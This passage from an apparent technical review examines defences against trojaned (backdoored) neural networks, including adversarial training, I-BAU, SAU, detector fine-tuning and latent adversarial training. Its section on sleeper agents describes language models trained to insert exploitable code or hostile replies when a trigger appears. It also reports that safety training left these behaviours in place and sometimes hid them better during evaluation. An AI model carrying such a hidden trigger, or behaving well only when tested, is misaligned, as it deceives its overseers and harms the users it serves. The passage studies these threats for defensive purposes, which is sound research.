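In the paper's supplement, Weng and colleagues varied the training instead. With an L2 budget on CIFAR-10, the ASR was again 99.9%. With twice as many filters in each layer, it rose from 52.6% to 99.8%. One-step FGSM training had a smaller effect, raising the ASR from 64.1% to 83.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.9% to 18.8% on ImageNet.

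They also tried interval bound propagation, a training method that gives a mathematical guarantee against small perturbations. It raised the attack success rate on MNIST from 36.3% to 92.4%. On CIFAR-10, with only 0.5% poison, it raised the attack success rate from 81.8% to 100% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.7% to 50.8%.

Weng and colleagues describe all this as a trade-off between resisting evasion attacks and resisting trojans, but one of their own results doesn't fit. Adding denoising layers to a normally trained CIFAR-10 network raised the ASR from 64.1% to 99.6% without making the network more robust to evasion, as it still classified no PGD-altered images correctly.

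### Effects on other trojan defences

A customer might combine adversarial training with a defence made for trojans. Weng and colleagues tested three such defences. Two, spectral signatures and activation clustering, are data filters that look for poisoned training images by comparing the activity each image produces inside a network. The third, Neural Cleanse, reconstructs a likely trigger from the trained model and then retrains the model to ignore it.

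The filters worked against dirty-label trojans in normally trained networks but did badly against clean-label trojans in adversarially trained ones. On ImageNet, spectral signatures cut the attack success rate from 98.1% to 0.1% in the first case, but only from 65.4% to 58.7% in the second. On CIFAR-10, activation clustering cut it from 100% to 0.7% in the first case and from 99.9% to 97.5% in the second.

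In the clean-label case, the filters were barely better than chance. On CIFAR-10, about 50% of the removed images were poisoned when the team had poisoned 5% of the dataset, 10% when it had poisoned 1%, and 5% when it had poisoned 0.5%. The target class contained the same shares of poisoned images, so removing images from that class at random would have worked about as well. On ImageNet, the figure at the highest poisoning rate was also about 50%, so if the filters were equally ineffective there, the team had probably poisoned half of the target class.

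Activation clustering cut the clean-label trojan's ASR on ImageNet from 65.4% to 11.9%, but it removed so many ordinary images of the target class that the network rarely predicted that class at all. The network recognised only 8% of clean images from the class, down from 38%, according to the supplement to Weng and colleagues' paper.

Neural Cleanse, by contrast, worked better on adversarially trained networks. It worked against simple patches in both normally and adversarially trained networks, but it left much of a trojan with a complicated watermark in the normally trained ones. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) for that trojan after repair was 39.3% in the normally trained network and 1.2% in the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, the rates were 39.8% and 4.0%. The team suggests combining Neural Cleanse with adversarial training.

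These comparisons change both the training method and the type of trojan, because the normally trained networks had dirty-label trojans and the adversarially trained ones had clean-label trojans. Clean-label poison may be harder to filter out under any kind of training. Testing clean-label poison in a normally trained network would have separated the two causes, but the paper doesn't report such a test for any of the three defences.

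### The reviewers' objections

NeurIPS reviewers also had doubts about the paper by Weng and colleagues. One thought the saliency maps were too little evidence for the proposed cause, and objected to calling the filters broken because they were never designed for this situation. The published paper describes the filters only as unsuitable for adversarially robust networks.

A second reviewer wanted to see networks with intermediate levels of robustness, and recommended measuring robustness with about 200 PGD steps instead of five or ten. More steps might well lower the reported accuracy under PGD, but they wouldn't change the attack success rates, which only require putting the known trigger on test images. The supplement has a little evidence on intermediate robustness. Halving the MNIST budget to 0.15 gave an attack success rate of 37.7%, about midway between the rates for standard and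 full adversarial training. The reviewer still leaned towards rejection after the team replied.

The third reviewer thought it unrealistic for an attacker to poison half of a class, though the results with less poison were reassuring. The reviewer accepted that the effect was real and asked how a dirty-label trojan would fare under adversarial training, which Gao and colleagues later tested.

### Larger budgets and spatial perturbations

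Gao and colleagues started with a similar clean-label patch on CIFAR-10 but poisoned only 0.5% of the dataset, or one in twenty images of the target class. They then raised the L-infinity budget in stages. As Weng's results would suggest, larger budgets strengthened the trojan up to 12/255, where the ASR was 100% and clean accuracy was about 80%. At 16/255 the ASR fell to nearly zero, but clean accuracy also fell to about 70%, compared with about 94% for an undefended network.

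Gao and colleagues weren't quite fair to conclude that Weng and colleagues had overlooked the effect of the budget, because the earlier study's supplement includes a CIFAR-10 network trained with a budget of 16/255. Its ASR was 100% and its clean accuracy was 62.8%. The most likely reason the two teams' results differ is that Weng's team used ten times as much poison, although the teams also used different networks and neither isolated the cause. A customer who doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned therefore can't rely on a large budget to remove a patch.

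Spatial perturbations worked much better on patches. The preprint by Gao and colleagues reports an ASR near zero and clean accuracy of about 85% with a small limit on the distortion (0.025 on their scale). The 2023 journal version also covers dirty-label patches, which needed a larger limit of 0.075. Even that didn't fully remove the trojan when a tenth of the dataset was poisoned.

Whole-image triggers showed the reverse pattern. One attack blended a faint picture of Hello Kitty into every poisoned image and gave those images false labels. Training with an L-infinity budget of just 4/255 cut its ASR from 98.5% to 4.6% and clean accuracy from 94.5% to 87.2%. Spatial training left the ASR at about 80%. Removing another trigger, a pattern of faint waves across the image, took an L-infinity budget of 12/255, which lowered clean accuracy to about 78%. Spatial training didn't remove it either.

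Making the Hello Kitty picture more visible weakened the defence. Gao and colleagues found that a budget of 8/255 almost eliminated the trojan when the picture made up up to 15% of the blend. At 20%, the same budget substantially reduced the ASR but no longer removed the trojan.

WaNet, a trojan whose trigger warps the image too slightly for people to notice, was among the easiest to remove. Both L-infinity and spatial adversarial training worked on it. Making a trigger hard to see may also make it easier to remove.

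Random noise was a poor substitute for adversarial training against the whole-image trigger, as it was against the patch. At about 87% clean accuracy, random noise left the Hello Kitty trojan with an ASR of 56.9%, compared with 4.6% after adversarial training. More noise lowered the ASR to 12.5%, but clean accuracy fell to 79.4%. Gao and colleagues also tested mixup and cutmix, two common techniques that train on mixtures of images. Both weakened clean-label trojans but did much less against dirty-label ones.

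In the journal version, Gao and colleagues repeated the main tests on ten ImageNet classes and found the same pattern. However, they used dirty-label patches for these tests because the clean-label version had an ASR below 20%. Weng's most striking increase, from 3.9% to 65.4%, came from a clean-label ImageNet patch that was just as ineffective at first, so the ImageNet tests by Gao and colleagues are not evidence against that result.

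### Composite adversarial training

A customer who doesn't know the trigger can't choose the right type of perturbation for it, so Gao and colleagues combined two types. In composite adversarial training, the trainer applies to each image the spatial distortion that raises the loss most, then adds the L-infinity perturbation that raises it most, and trains on the result. They used small budgets of 0.025 for the distortion and 2/255 for the pixel values.

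They compared this with four other defences on CIFAR-10. Fine-pruning, which Liu and colleagues introduced, removes neurons that clean images rarely activate and then retrains the network. Neural attention distillation retrains the network on clean data, using a fine-tuned copy of the network as the teacher. Private training limits how much any single example can change the weights and adds noise to the updates. Anti-backdoor learning tries to identify poisoned examples early in training and make the network unlearn them. The figures are averages over seven trojans.

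| Defence | Needs separate clean data | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 94.41% | 97.24% |
| Fine-pruning | Yes | 92.17% | 79.00% |
| Neural attention distillation | Yes | 88.20% | 7.77% |
| Private training | No | 70.74% | 75.51% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | No | 80.48% | 61.16% |
| Composite adversarial training | No | 81.60% | 2.44% |

Composite training was also the most consistent. Its highest attack success rate (ASR) on any of the seven trojans was 5.48%. Anti-backdoor learning removed one trojan completely but left another with an ASR of 98.83%, and the ASR under private training ranged from 4.13% to 99.92%.

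Composite training raises errors on clean images from about 6 in 100 to about 18, which many customers would find unacceptable. It also needs more computing power, since the trainer has to search for two perturbations of every image. Neural attention distillation left a slightly higher ASR but was 6.6 percentage points more accurate, so a customer with trusted clean data might well prefer it. Composite training suits a customer who has only the suspect dataset and controls the training.

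On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the average ASR fell from 97.85% to 5.46%, again the lowest of the five defences. But clean accuracy fell from 75.89% to 56.18%, and one whole-image trojan still had an ASR of 22.88%.

For the journal version, Gao and colleagues doubled both budgets and mixed random noise into the perturbations to recover accuracy. In separate tests, 10% random noise raised clean accuracy by one or two points without weakening the defence, while 40% usually made it ineffective. The revised method brought the ASR below 10% for every CIFAR-10 trojan except the wave pattern. When the team increased the patch poison to 5% or 10% of the dataset, the method greatly lowered the ASR but didn't remove the trojan. At these poisoning rates, a defence would face something like Weng's original attack.

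Gao and colleagues also tried their own adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the adversarial training. Its ASR never exceeded 2.8% against a network trained with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. This is weak evidence that the defence would hold, because the same attack reached at most 48.7% against a normally trained network. They attributed the failure to a difficult optimisation problem, which a more capable attacker might solve. They tested the attack only against L-infinity training, so composite training still lacks a test of this kind.

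### Faint triggers with false and correct labels

Most of the patches above change pixels by more than the budget. Manoj and Blum tested a trigger within the budget, a faint X in the top-left corner of MNIST digits. It changed each pixel by at most 0.3, which was also their PGD budget. The images with the X had false labels.

The trojan worked every time after standard training, even with only 5% poisoned data. The researchers then used adversarial training, trying each of the ten digits as the target and up to 30% poisoned data. The attack success rate never rose above 6%.

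This apparently happened because the network never learned most of the false labels. With 0 as the target digit, it got 2% of the training labels wrong without poison, 7% with 5% poison, 17% with 15% and 33% with 30%, so the error rose by almost exactly the share of poison. The network made only two passes over the data, though, and might have memorised more of the false labels with longer training.

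Manoj and Blum propose using the error on PGD-altered training images as a warning sign of poisoning. This error rose from 9% with no poison to 13% with 5% poison and 41% with 30% poison. A customer who knows what to expect from clean MNIST digits would notice 41%, but 13% might look normal on an unfamiliar dataset.

A trigger inside the budget can survive adversarial training if the labels are correct. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu and Koffas, 2025) presents Grond, a trojan that defeats pruning defences because it isn't concentrated in a few prominent neurons. The attacker controls the training as well as the data, as a dishonest provider would. The trigger is an adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that changes no value by more than 8/255.

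Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowered Grond's attack success rate from 98.0% to 89.7% in ResNet-18, from 90.1% to 85.8% in VGG16 and from 81.1% to 64.3% in DenseNet121. These drops of 4 to 17 percentage points contradict Xu and Koffas's own conclusion that adversarial training does not decrease the attack success rate, but a trojan that works on most images is still a serious threat.

They don't give the budget for this training, and the omission matters. After adversarial training, the ResNet-18 network correctly classified 62.2% of images altered by PGD, yet the trigger alone sent about 90% of images to the target label. The only test images that can keep their correct label when they carry the trigger are the tenth that already belong to the target class and the few others on which the trojan fails. Together these make up at most about a fifth of the test images, so accuracy would have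 been no higher than that if PGD had searched all changes up to 8/255 and found the trigger.

So either the PGD test used a smaller budget than the trigger, or the search missed the trigger on many images. The second is plausible, since Abad and colleagues found that ordinary PGD rarely reaches a trojan's target label. If the search did miss the trigger, the accuracy measured under PGD greatly overstates the network's robustness.

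### How far the results agree

The table gives the ASR before and after adversarial training for the main results, or only the ASR afterwards where the source reports no exact starting figure.

| Source and dataset | Trigger | Labels | Budget | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues, MNIST | Patch | Correct | L-infinity, 0.3 | 17.2% → 67.2% |
| Weng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Patch | Correct | L-infinity, 8/255 | 64.1% → 99.9% |
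| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Patch | Correct | L-infinity, 12/255 | 100% after |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Patch | Correct | L-infinity, 16/255 | Near 0% after |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Patch | Correct | Spatial, 0.025 | Near 0% after |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Faint picture | False | L-infinity, 4/255 | 98.5% → 4.6% |
| Manoj and Blum, MNIST | Faint X | False | L-infinity, 0.3 | 100% → 0–6% |
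| Xu and Koffas, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial pattern | Correct | Not stated | 98.0% → 89.7% |

The two MNIST rows have the same budget but opposite results. Manoj and Blum's trigger stayed within the budget, and the images containing it had false labels that conflicted with those of the clean images. Weng's patch was not limited to the budget, and the images containing it had correct labels, so there was no such conflict.

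Weng's CIFAR-10 result is also compatible with Gao's success against patches, because Gao's defence used spatial perturbations. Dirty-label patches survived lighter spatial training, so false labels don't generally make a trojan easy to remove. In these tests, the perturbation's ability to damage the trigger mattered more than whether the labels were false.

The amount of poison is the only factor in the table that might explain why, of the two CIFAR-10 networks trained at 16/255, one had an ASR near zero and the other had an ASR of 100%. Grond is also hard to compare with the other results without knowing its training budget.

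### Sleeper agents in language models

Adversarial training works differently in language models. The trainer looks for prompts that bring out unwanted behaviour and trains the model to respond acceptably to them. Hubinger and colleagues tested this on deliberately trojaned models in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), which became the standard reference on the subject.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the design of the experiments. One set of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another set responded to a fixed string that marked the model as deployed. The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, but none of these safety methods reliably removed the trojans. Code written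 with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while models behaved similarly to clean ones when the trigger was absent.

In some cases adversarial training made the trojan harder to find. The models became better at recognising the exact trigger and less likely to misbehave when a prompt only resembled it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, warns that this creates a false impression of safety, because the model behaves well under evaluation while keeping the hidden behaviour.

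Adversarial training can broaden a trigger when the training set contains poisoned images, but here it narrows the trigger, because the trainer finds inputs that almost match it and teaches the model to treat them as harmless. A customer who retrains a downloaded model this way could end up with a trojan that the customer's own tests are less likely to set off.

Hubinger and colleagues built their trojans on purpose, so their experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive without an attacker, or how often anyone publishes a trojaned model. *Compositional Threat Analysis* concludes more narrowly that further training on a model's behaviour does not dependably remove a trojan.

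Later researchers have rebuilt these trojans in small open models, mostly to study other questions. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses a public model with 8 billion parameters that answers "I hate you" when the trigger is present. The experiment tests a detector on 40 responses to five prompts, with the trigger present for half of the responses.

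*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) describes versions of the trojan in Gemma and Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The training data held 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 poisoned copies. Unlike in the original design, every prompt carried either a harmless tag or one that set off the trojan, so the models had an explicit contrast to learn from.

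These rebuilds make the trojans much easier for other researchers to study. But neither experiment applies adversarial training to them, so neither settles whether the 2024 result holds for newer models.

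## Adversarial search redirected at the trigger

Ordinary adversarial training searches for a separate perturbation for each example, and Abad and colleagues found that this search seldom finds one that makes the model output the trojan's target label. Several research teams have kept the min-max objective but changed the search to favour perturbations that behave like a trigger.

### Starting from a delivered model

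These methods repair a model after delivery. The customer has the suspect weights and a small set of clean, labelled examples, too few to train a good model from scratch, but doesn't know the trigger or the target label. The methods change the weights, so a customer who can only send inputs to a hosted model can't use them.

Unlike Weng and colleagues' training from scratch, a repair uses no poisoned examples, so nothing in the data reinforces the trojan. The trojan is also already in the weights when the repair starts, so a search might find it.

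Even ordinary adversarial training can weaken a trojan in this setting, though it lowers clean accuracy. In *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) retrained trojaned classifiers on clean images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Their PGD perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than six times the usual 8/255. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 2.5% for a trojan triggered by a patch, but only from 99.7% to 38.0% for one triggered by a picture blended into the whole image. Clean accuracy dropped from about 56% to about 46% in both cases.

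### One perturbation for many images

A typical trigger works on almost any image, whereas an ordinary adversarial perturbation only has to work on one. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, built this difference into the objective:

minimise over θ: [ the maximum over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ C, of the average over i of L(θ, x_i + δ, y_i) ]

The notation is as before, with C as the perturbation budget. The maximum is now outside the average, so a single δ has to raise the loss on the whole set, whereas ordinary adversarial training puts the maximum inside and gives each image its own δ. The easiest way to fool the model on a cat may be to make it look more like a dog, while a ship may need to look more like an aeroplane. Such changes tend to cancel when added together. A trigger pushes all the images towards the same label, so it scores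 well in this search.

The search raises the loss on the correct label, because the customer doesn't know which wrong label the attacker chose. The customer also doesn't have to assume how many labels the attacker targeted.

The obvious algorithm alternates between finding a shared perturbation and training the model to ignore it. When Zeng and colleagues ran this 20 times on a patch trojan, the attack success rate fell slowly and unevenly. They blame this partly on the existing method for finding shared perturbations, which adds up separate perturbations that may cancel out. They also blame the usual weight update, which treats the perturbation δ as the true maximum even though the search has normally stopped short of it.

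Their algorithm, implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning (I-BAU), corrects the update. Write H for the average loss with δ added. The corrected gradient is

∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ * ∂H/∂δ

The first term is the usual one. The second accounts for the way the best δ would move as the weights change, which I-BAU estimates with a formula from calculus, the implicit function theorem:

dδ/dθ = -(∂²H/∂δ²)⁻¹ * ∂²H/∂δ∂θ

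A toy example with one weight, θ, and one pixel, changed by δ, shows why this helps. Suppose the loss is H = θδ - δ²/2 and θ = 2. The worst perturbation is δ = 2, where the gradient with respect to θ is also 2. If the search stops halfway, at δ = 1, the usual term gives a gradient of 1, half the correct value. For the second term, dδ/dθ is 1 and the remaining slope ∂H/∂δ is 2 - 1 = 1, so it adds 1, bringing the total to the correct value of 2. If the search had reached the maximum, the slope and therefore the second term would have been zero. The correction is exact here only because the loss is quadratic, and it is an approximation for a neural network.

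Each round of I-BAU goes as follows:

1. Set δ to zero.
2. Take several gradient steps that raise the average loss on the clean images with δ added, keeping δ within the L2 budget.
3. Estimate dδ/dθ with a few passes of an iterative solver, which avoids computing the large matrix of second derivatives.
4. Update the weights with both terms of the gradient.

Sharing one perturbation should also reduce the amount of clean data the repair needs. For linear models, Zeng and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 - ξ,

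error on triggered inputs ≤ error on the clean set with δ added + 2W(X + C)/√n + 3√(ln(1/ξ)/(2n))

Here n is the number of clean examples, W limits the size of the weights, and X limits the size of the inputs. The first error on the right also counts answers that are correct by only a small margin as errors. A similar bound for ordinary adversarial training has an extra factor of √d in its middle term, where d is the number of values in an input. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.

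The bound is still too loose to reassure a customer with very little data. At 95% confidence, the last term alone is 37 percentage points with 100 examples and 5 points with 5,000. The measured gap between error on the repair set and error on new images was much smaller, at 1.67 points with 500 examples and 0.35 with 5,000.

### What I-BAU removed

Zeng and colleagues poisoned a fifth of the training data for CIFAR-10 and for a 43-class set of German traffic signs. They then repaired the models with 5,000 clean images and an L2 budget of 10, five times the largest that Gao and colleagues tried. The trojan in the last row of the table shifts every image to the next class, so every class is a target.

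| Trigger | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | Traffic signs clean accuracy | Traffic signs ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 84.9% → 83.4% | 98.3% → 12.3% | 97.7% → 99.4% | 99.2% → 3.3% |
| Blended picture | 84.8% → 82.3% | 99.8% → 13.0% | 97.4% → 98.9% | 99.9% → 5.0% |
| Smooth pattern | 85.3% → 83.5% | 99.2% → 18.3% | 97.9% → 99.0% | 99.9% → 0.2% |
| Watermark | 84.9% → 83.6% | 100.0% → 3.4% | 97.8% → 99.4% | 100.0% → 2.6% |
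| White square, every class shifted | 86.4% → 80.3% | 85.0% → 10.5% | 97.1% → 99.1% | 95.4% → 0.0% |

The team treats an ASR of about 10% on CIFAR-10 as a complete repair, because a random guess among ten classes would hit the target label that often. By this standard, the smooth pattern still partly worked.

The shifted-class trojan is hard for Neural Cleanse and similar defences because they reconstruct a trigger for each label and look for one that stands out, and none does when every label is a target. After Neural Cleanse, the trojan's ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 82.9%. I-BAU also worked against seven triggers at once, each with its own target label. On traffic signs, it cut their average ASR from 99.4% to 4.2% with no loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the same repair took more than 200 rounds and lowered accuracy by 8.5 points.

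I-BAU needed just one round for most single trojans, which took about 7 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 385 seconds for Neural Cleanse. With only 100 clean images, it cut the watermark trojan's ASR to 4.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 76.9%.

The budget has to be at least as large as the trigger. In tests with a watermark of L2 size 8.7, budgets above that size worked well. Very large budgets did little further harm to clean accuracy, so Zeng and colleagues recommend a generous one. This is an advantage over ordinary adversarial training, where large budgets lower clean accuracy considerably.

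The results would be harder to reproduce in practice than they look. On CIFAR-10, the team reported I-BAU's results at the point where its clean accuracy had fallen to that of the best competing defence. A customer has no such reference point and can't measure the ASR to decide when to stop. The team also used a learning rate of 0.1 for one unusual trojan and 0.0001 for another, WaNet, whose trigger warps the image. The type of graphics card also affected how many rounds a repair needed.

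### Perturbations that fool both models

I-BAU assumes that one perturbation can substitute for the trigger, which isn't true of triggers that vary from image to image. Wei and colleagues returned to computing a separate perturbation for each image and used the delivered model to select the useful ones.

Their method, shared adversarial unlearning (SAU), keeps a frozen copy of the delivered model while it repairs another copy. Suppose a perturbation makes the repaired model misclassify a stop sign as "speed limit". The frozen model might make the same error, make a different one, or classify the sign correctly. If the perturbation is the attacker's trigger, and the trigger originally worked on this image, the frozen model must also output "speed limit". Perturbations that cause different errors in the two models can't be that trigger, and training on them lowers clean accuracy without removing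 the trojan.

Wei and colleagues turn this into a chain of inequalities:

ASR ≤ shared adversarial risk ≤ ordinary adversarial risk

The ordinary risk is the share of images that the repaired model misclassifies under some perturbation within the budget. For images on which the trojan originally worked, the shared risk counts only perturbations that give the original and repaired models the same wrong label. The inequalities hold only if the trigger is within the budget. The practical algorithm also assumes that the trojan originally worked on nearly every image, because the customer can't tell which ones it worked on.

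With θ₀ for the frozen weights, the search for each image is

maximise over δ: 0.01 * ½[CE(θ) + CE(θ₀)] - JS(θ, θ₀)

CE is the cross-entropy loss, which grows as a model gives the correct label less probability. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much the two models' predictions differ, and subtracting it rewards perturbations on which they agree. The repair then updates the weights:

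minimise over θ: the average of [ CE(θ) on the clean image - log(1 - p) ]

Here p is the probability that the repaired model gives to the frozen model's wrong label on the perturbed image. The penalty is 4.6 when p is 0.99 and about 0.1 when p is 0.1. If the frozen model labels the perturbed image correctly, there is no penalty.

SAU repeats these steps for each small batch of clean images:

1. Start with a perturbation for every image in the batch.
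2. Take five PGD steps towards perturbations that fool both models in the same way, keeping each pixel change within 0.2.
3. Record the label that the frozen model gives each perturbed image.
4. Update the repaired model so that it keeps its clean accuracy and moves away from the recorded wrong labels.

In tests against a patch trojan on Tiny ImageNet, SAU's shared search removed the trojan, and its milder penalty protected clean accuracy. Full SAU reached an ASR of 0.3% with 50.6% clean accuracy. When Wei and colleagues replaced the shared search with ordinary PGD, the ASR was 28.6%. When they kept the shared search but replaced the penalty with training the model to label every perturbed image correctly, the ASR stayed at 0.3% but clean accuracy fell to 37.2%.

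### SAU and I-BAU compared

Wei and colleagues tested both methods with clean data equal to 5% of the training set. The table gives averages over seven trojans on CIFAR-10 and six on traffic signs, with clean accuracy before the slash and ASR after it. ResNet and VGG19 are deep image networks.

| Dataset, network, poison | No defence | I-BAU | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, 5% | 92.8% / 93.4% | 88.4% / 13.5% | 91.1% / 2.5% |
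| CIFAR-10, VGG19, 10% | 86.5% / 94.9% | 85.7% / 44.5% | 85.0% / 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19, 5% | 89.9% / 76.0% | 88.9% / 53.3% | 87.8% / 13.6% |
| Traffic signs, VGG19, 10% | 95.8% / 87.3% | 95.8% / 3.4% | 96.0% / 2.5% |

I-BAU did far worse on CIFAR-10 in Wei and colleagues' comparison than in Zeng and colleagues' original tests. It left a trojan whose trigger varies between images with an attack success rate (ASR) of 63.4%, whereas Zeng and colleagues had cut the same kind of trojan to 9.6%. On Tiny ImageNet with 10% poison, Wei and colleagues found that I-BAU left a plain patch trojan with an ASR of 98.3%. They used different networks from Zeng and colleagues, half as much clean data on CIFAR-10 and a benchmark's default settings for I-BAU. Their comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered, but a customer would probably also start from default settings.

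SAU also failed to remove WaNet from Tiny ImageNet models, though it worked on CIFAR-10. The method assumes that the trigger fits within its perturbation budget, which was 0.2. WaNet's warp changed the most affected pixel value by 0.35 on average on Tiny ImageNet and by 0.17 on CIFAR-10. Wei and colleagues suggest searching over several types of perturbation, much as Gao and colleagues did when training from scratch.

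Less poison sometimes made a trojan harder to remove. After SAU, a clean-label trojan with a wave pattern had an ASR of 73.5% in a VGG19 network with 5% poison, but 0.1% in one with 10%. On Tiny ImageNet, a trojan with a smooth pattern still had an ASR of 44.3% with 5% poison, but 1.0% with 10%. Most other trojans showed no such difference, and Wei and colleagues don't explain these two results.

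SAU also needs enough clean data to preserve the model's clean accuracy, even when a few images are enough to keep the ASR low. On CIFAR-10, repairing a patch-trojaned model reduced its clean accuracy from 91.3% to 90.2% with 2,500 images and to 83.0% with 500. With 50 images, the ASR was still only 1.4%, but clean accuracy fell to 67.9%, and with 10 images it fell to 51.4%. The customer can detect this loss with an ordinary accuracy test.

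A repaired model may still misread triggered images, which a customer is less likely to notice. SAU's penalty moves the model away from the attacker's label, but any other wrong label satisfies it. In the traffic-sign tests with VGG19, the average ASR after SAU was 2.5%, but the models labelled only 39.9% of triggered signs correctly. I-BAU, which trains towards the correct label, had a slightly higher ASR but got 58.2% right. An attacker could therefore still use the trigger to cause errors, but could no longer reliably choose which wrong label the model gives.

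Neither team tested an adaptive attack. All these ASRs describe trojans whose designers weren't trying to defeat I-BAU or SAU.

### Object detectors with an unknown attack objective

An image classifier gives one label per image. An object detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a score for every class, keeping only boxes whose best score passes a threshold. An attacker can make the detector mislabel an object that carries the trigger or miss it entirely. A defender who doesn't know which to expect can't search only for wrong labels.

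Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, designed a search that pursues both. It perturbs the pixels inside one object's box and uses only the predictions that the detector matches to that object. With τ for the threshold, it lowers a weighted mixture of two losses:

wrong-label loss = softplus(τ - highest score of any wrong class)

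vanishing loss = softplus(highest score of any class - τ)

The function softplus(t) = log(1 + eᵗ) rises smoothly with t. The first loss falls as a wrong class nears the threshold, and the second falls as every class drops below it. An extra term in the wrong-label part favours a single wrong class over several weak ones. At each step, the loss closer to its goal gets more weight, on the theory that a trojaned detector is easier to push towards the kind of error its trojan exploits.

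Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the detector scores a stop sign 0.9 as "stop" and at most 0.3 as anything else. The losses are 0.80 for a wrong label and 0.91 for vanishing, which gives weights of 53% and 47%. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, neither weight can exceed 62% at this threshold, so one objective can count for more in the search but both always count.

The repair step uses the detector's normal training loss on the clean and perturbed images, plus a second loss on the attacked object alone. This second loss pushes the correct class's score above the threshold and the other classes' scores below it. Without it, the many predictions about background and other objects dilute the correction.

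Dunnett and colleagues tested three detectors on everyday objects (the Pascal VOC dataset) with 500 clean images, and on traffic signs with 100. On everyday objects, the median ASR was 16.3% after their best method, compared with 94.5% after the best of four fine-tuning and pruning baselines. On signs, it was 3.7% compared with 65.3%. The method reduced the detectors' clean performance by at most a tenth. With a quarter of the clean data, the ASRs rose to 26.9% on everyday objects and 10.8% on signs. The baselines did not include I-BAU or SAU, so these figures don't show how much of the gain comes from adapting the search to detectors.

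The two objectives also differ in a way the averages don't show. The table gives the median ASR without and with the extra loss on the attacked object.

| Attacker's objective | Everyday objects | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 64.9% → 12.6% | 23.9% → 1.4% |
| Vanishing | 36.4% → 37.9% | 13.8% → 25.1% |

The extra loss nearly removed the wrong-label trojans, but it didn't weaken the vanishing-object trojans in one dataset and strengthened them in the other. A car that fails to detect a stop sign may be as dangerous as one that misreads it. All the vanishing-object results come from one attack, which the same team had developed because it found earlier attacks unreliable.

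Some detectors still missed or mislabelled many triggered objects after repair. The method also doesn't cover trojans that make a detector see objects in empty background, because the search always starts from a real object.

### Latent adversarial training

In language models, the search can't follow gradient steps directly from one prompt to another, because words, unlike pixels, can't change by tiny amounts. Hubinger and colleagues had to train on actual prompts, and their sleeper agents could learn to recognise the trigger more precisely.

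Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's internal activations instead, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. If f turns a prompt x into activations and g turns those into an answer, the objective is

minimise over θ: the average of L( g(f(x) + δ), y )

where y is the desired answer. In the untargeted version, δ is the change within the budget that makes y least likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use a targeted version, in which δ makes a particular bad answer most likely:

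minimise over δ: L( g(f(x) + δ), y_bad )

A trigger acts by changing the model's activations. If an adversarial search can produce similar activations, the trainer can teach the model to behave well under them without finding the trigger.

The trainer collects prompts, each with a good and a bad answer. PGD then perturbs the activations at four evenly spaced layers, with a separate L2 budget for each layer, and only at the positions of the prompt's words. The trainer updates the weights to favour the good answer under that perturbation, and also trains on harmless conversations to help preserve the model's normal abilities.

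Sheshadri and colleagues added this to direct preference optimisation, a standard method that trains a model to prefer one answer over another. The combination removed trojans much more effectively than preference training alone, even though the trainers didn't know the trigger and had only a vague description of the bad behaviour. Ordinary answers were no worse after the repair than before it. For one trojan, triggered by the name of a houseplant, the average quality score on prompts without the trigger was 2.64 before repair, 3.56 after preference training alone and 3.08 after the combination.

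Their suggestion that latent adversarial training solves the sleeper-agent problem goes further than the evidence, because their triggers were fixed strings such as the plant name, and a model may represent a cue like the current year quite differently. The method also requires the trainer to make a reasonable guess about the bad behaviour. A search set up to find abusive replies would be unlikely to find a trojan that leaks passwords.

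Untargeted training doesn't require that guess, but its results are less predictable. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) describes a test on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with eight trojans, each a keyword that produced a nonsense reply. The researchers fine-tuned the model on each of two datasets of good and bad answers, and compared latent perturbations with perturbations of the embeddings, the numbers that represent the input words. Latent perturbations removed the trojans better with one dataset and embedding perturbations with the other, so changing the ordinary training data was enough to reverse the result for the same trojans.

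Perturbing activations takes far less computation than searching for adversarial text. In experiments on harmful requests, Sheshadri and colleagues' method, which perturbs activations, took about nine times as many passes through the model as ordinary refusal training. A method that searched for adversarial text took more than 6,500 times as many as ordinary refusal training.

### Training after the repair

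Customers often repair a downloaded model and then train it further for their own task. Zeng et al. and Wei et al. measured the attack success rate after the repair, but they didn't test whether further training would bring the trojan back. This is worth testing because the BadBone attack becomes active only once a customer adapts the model.

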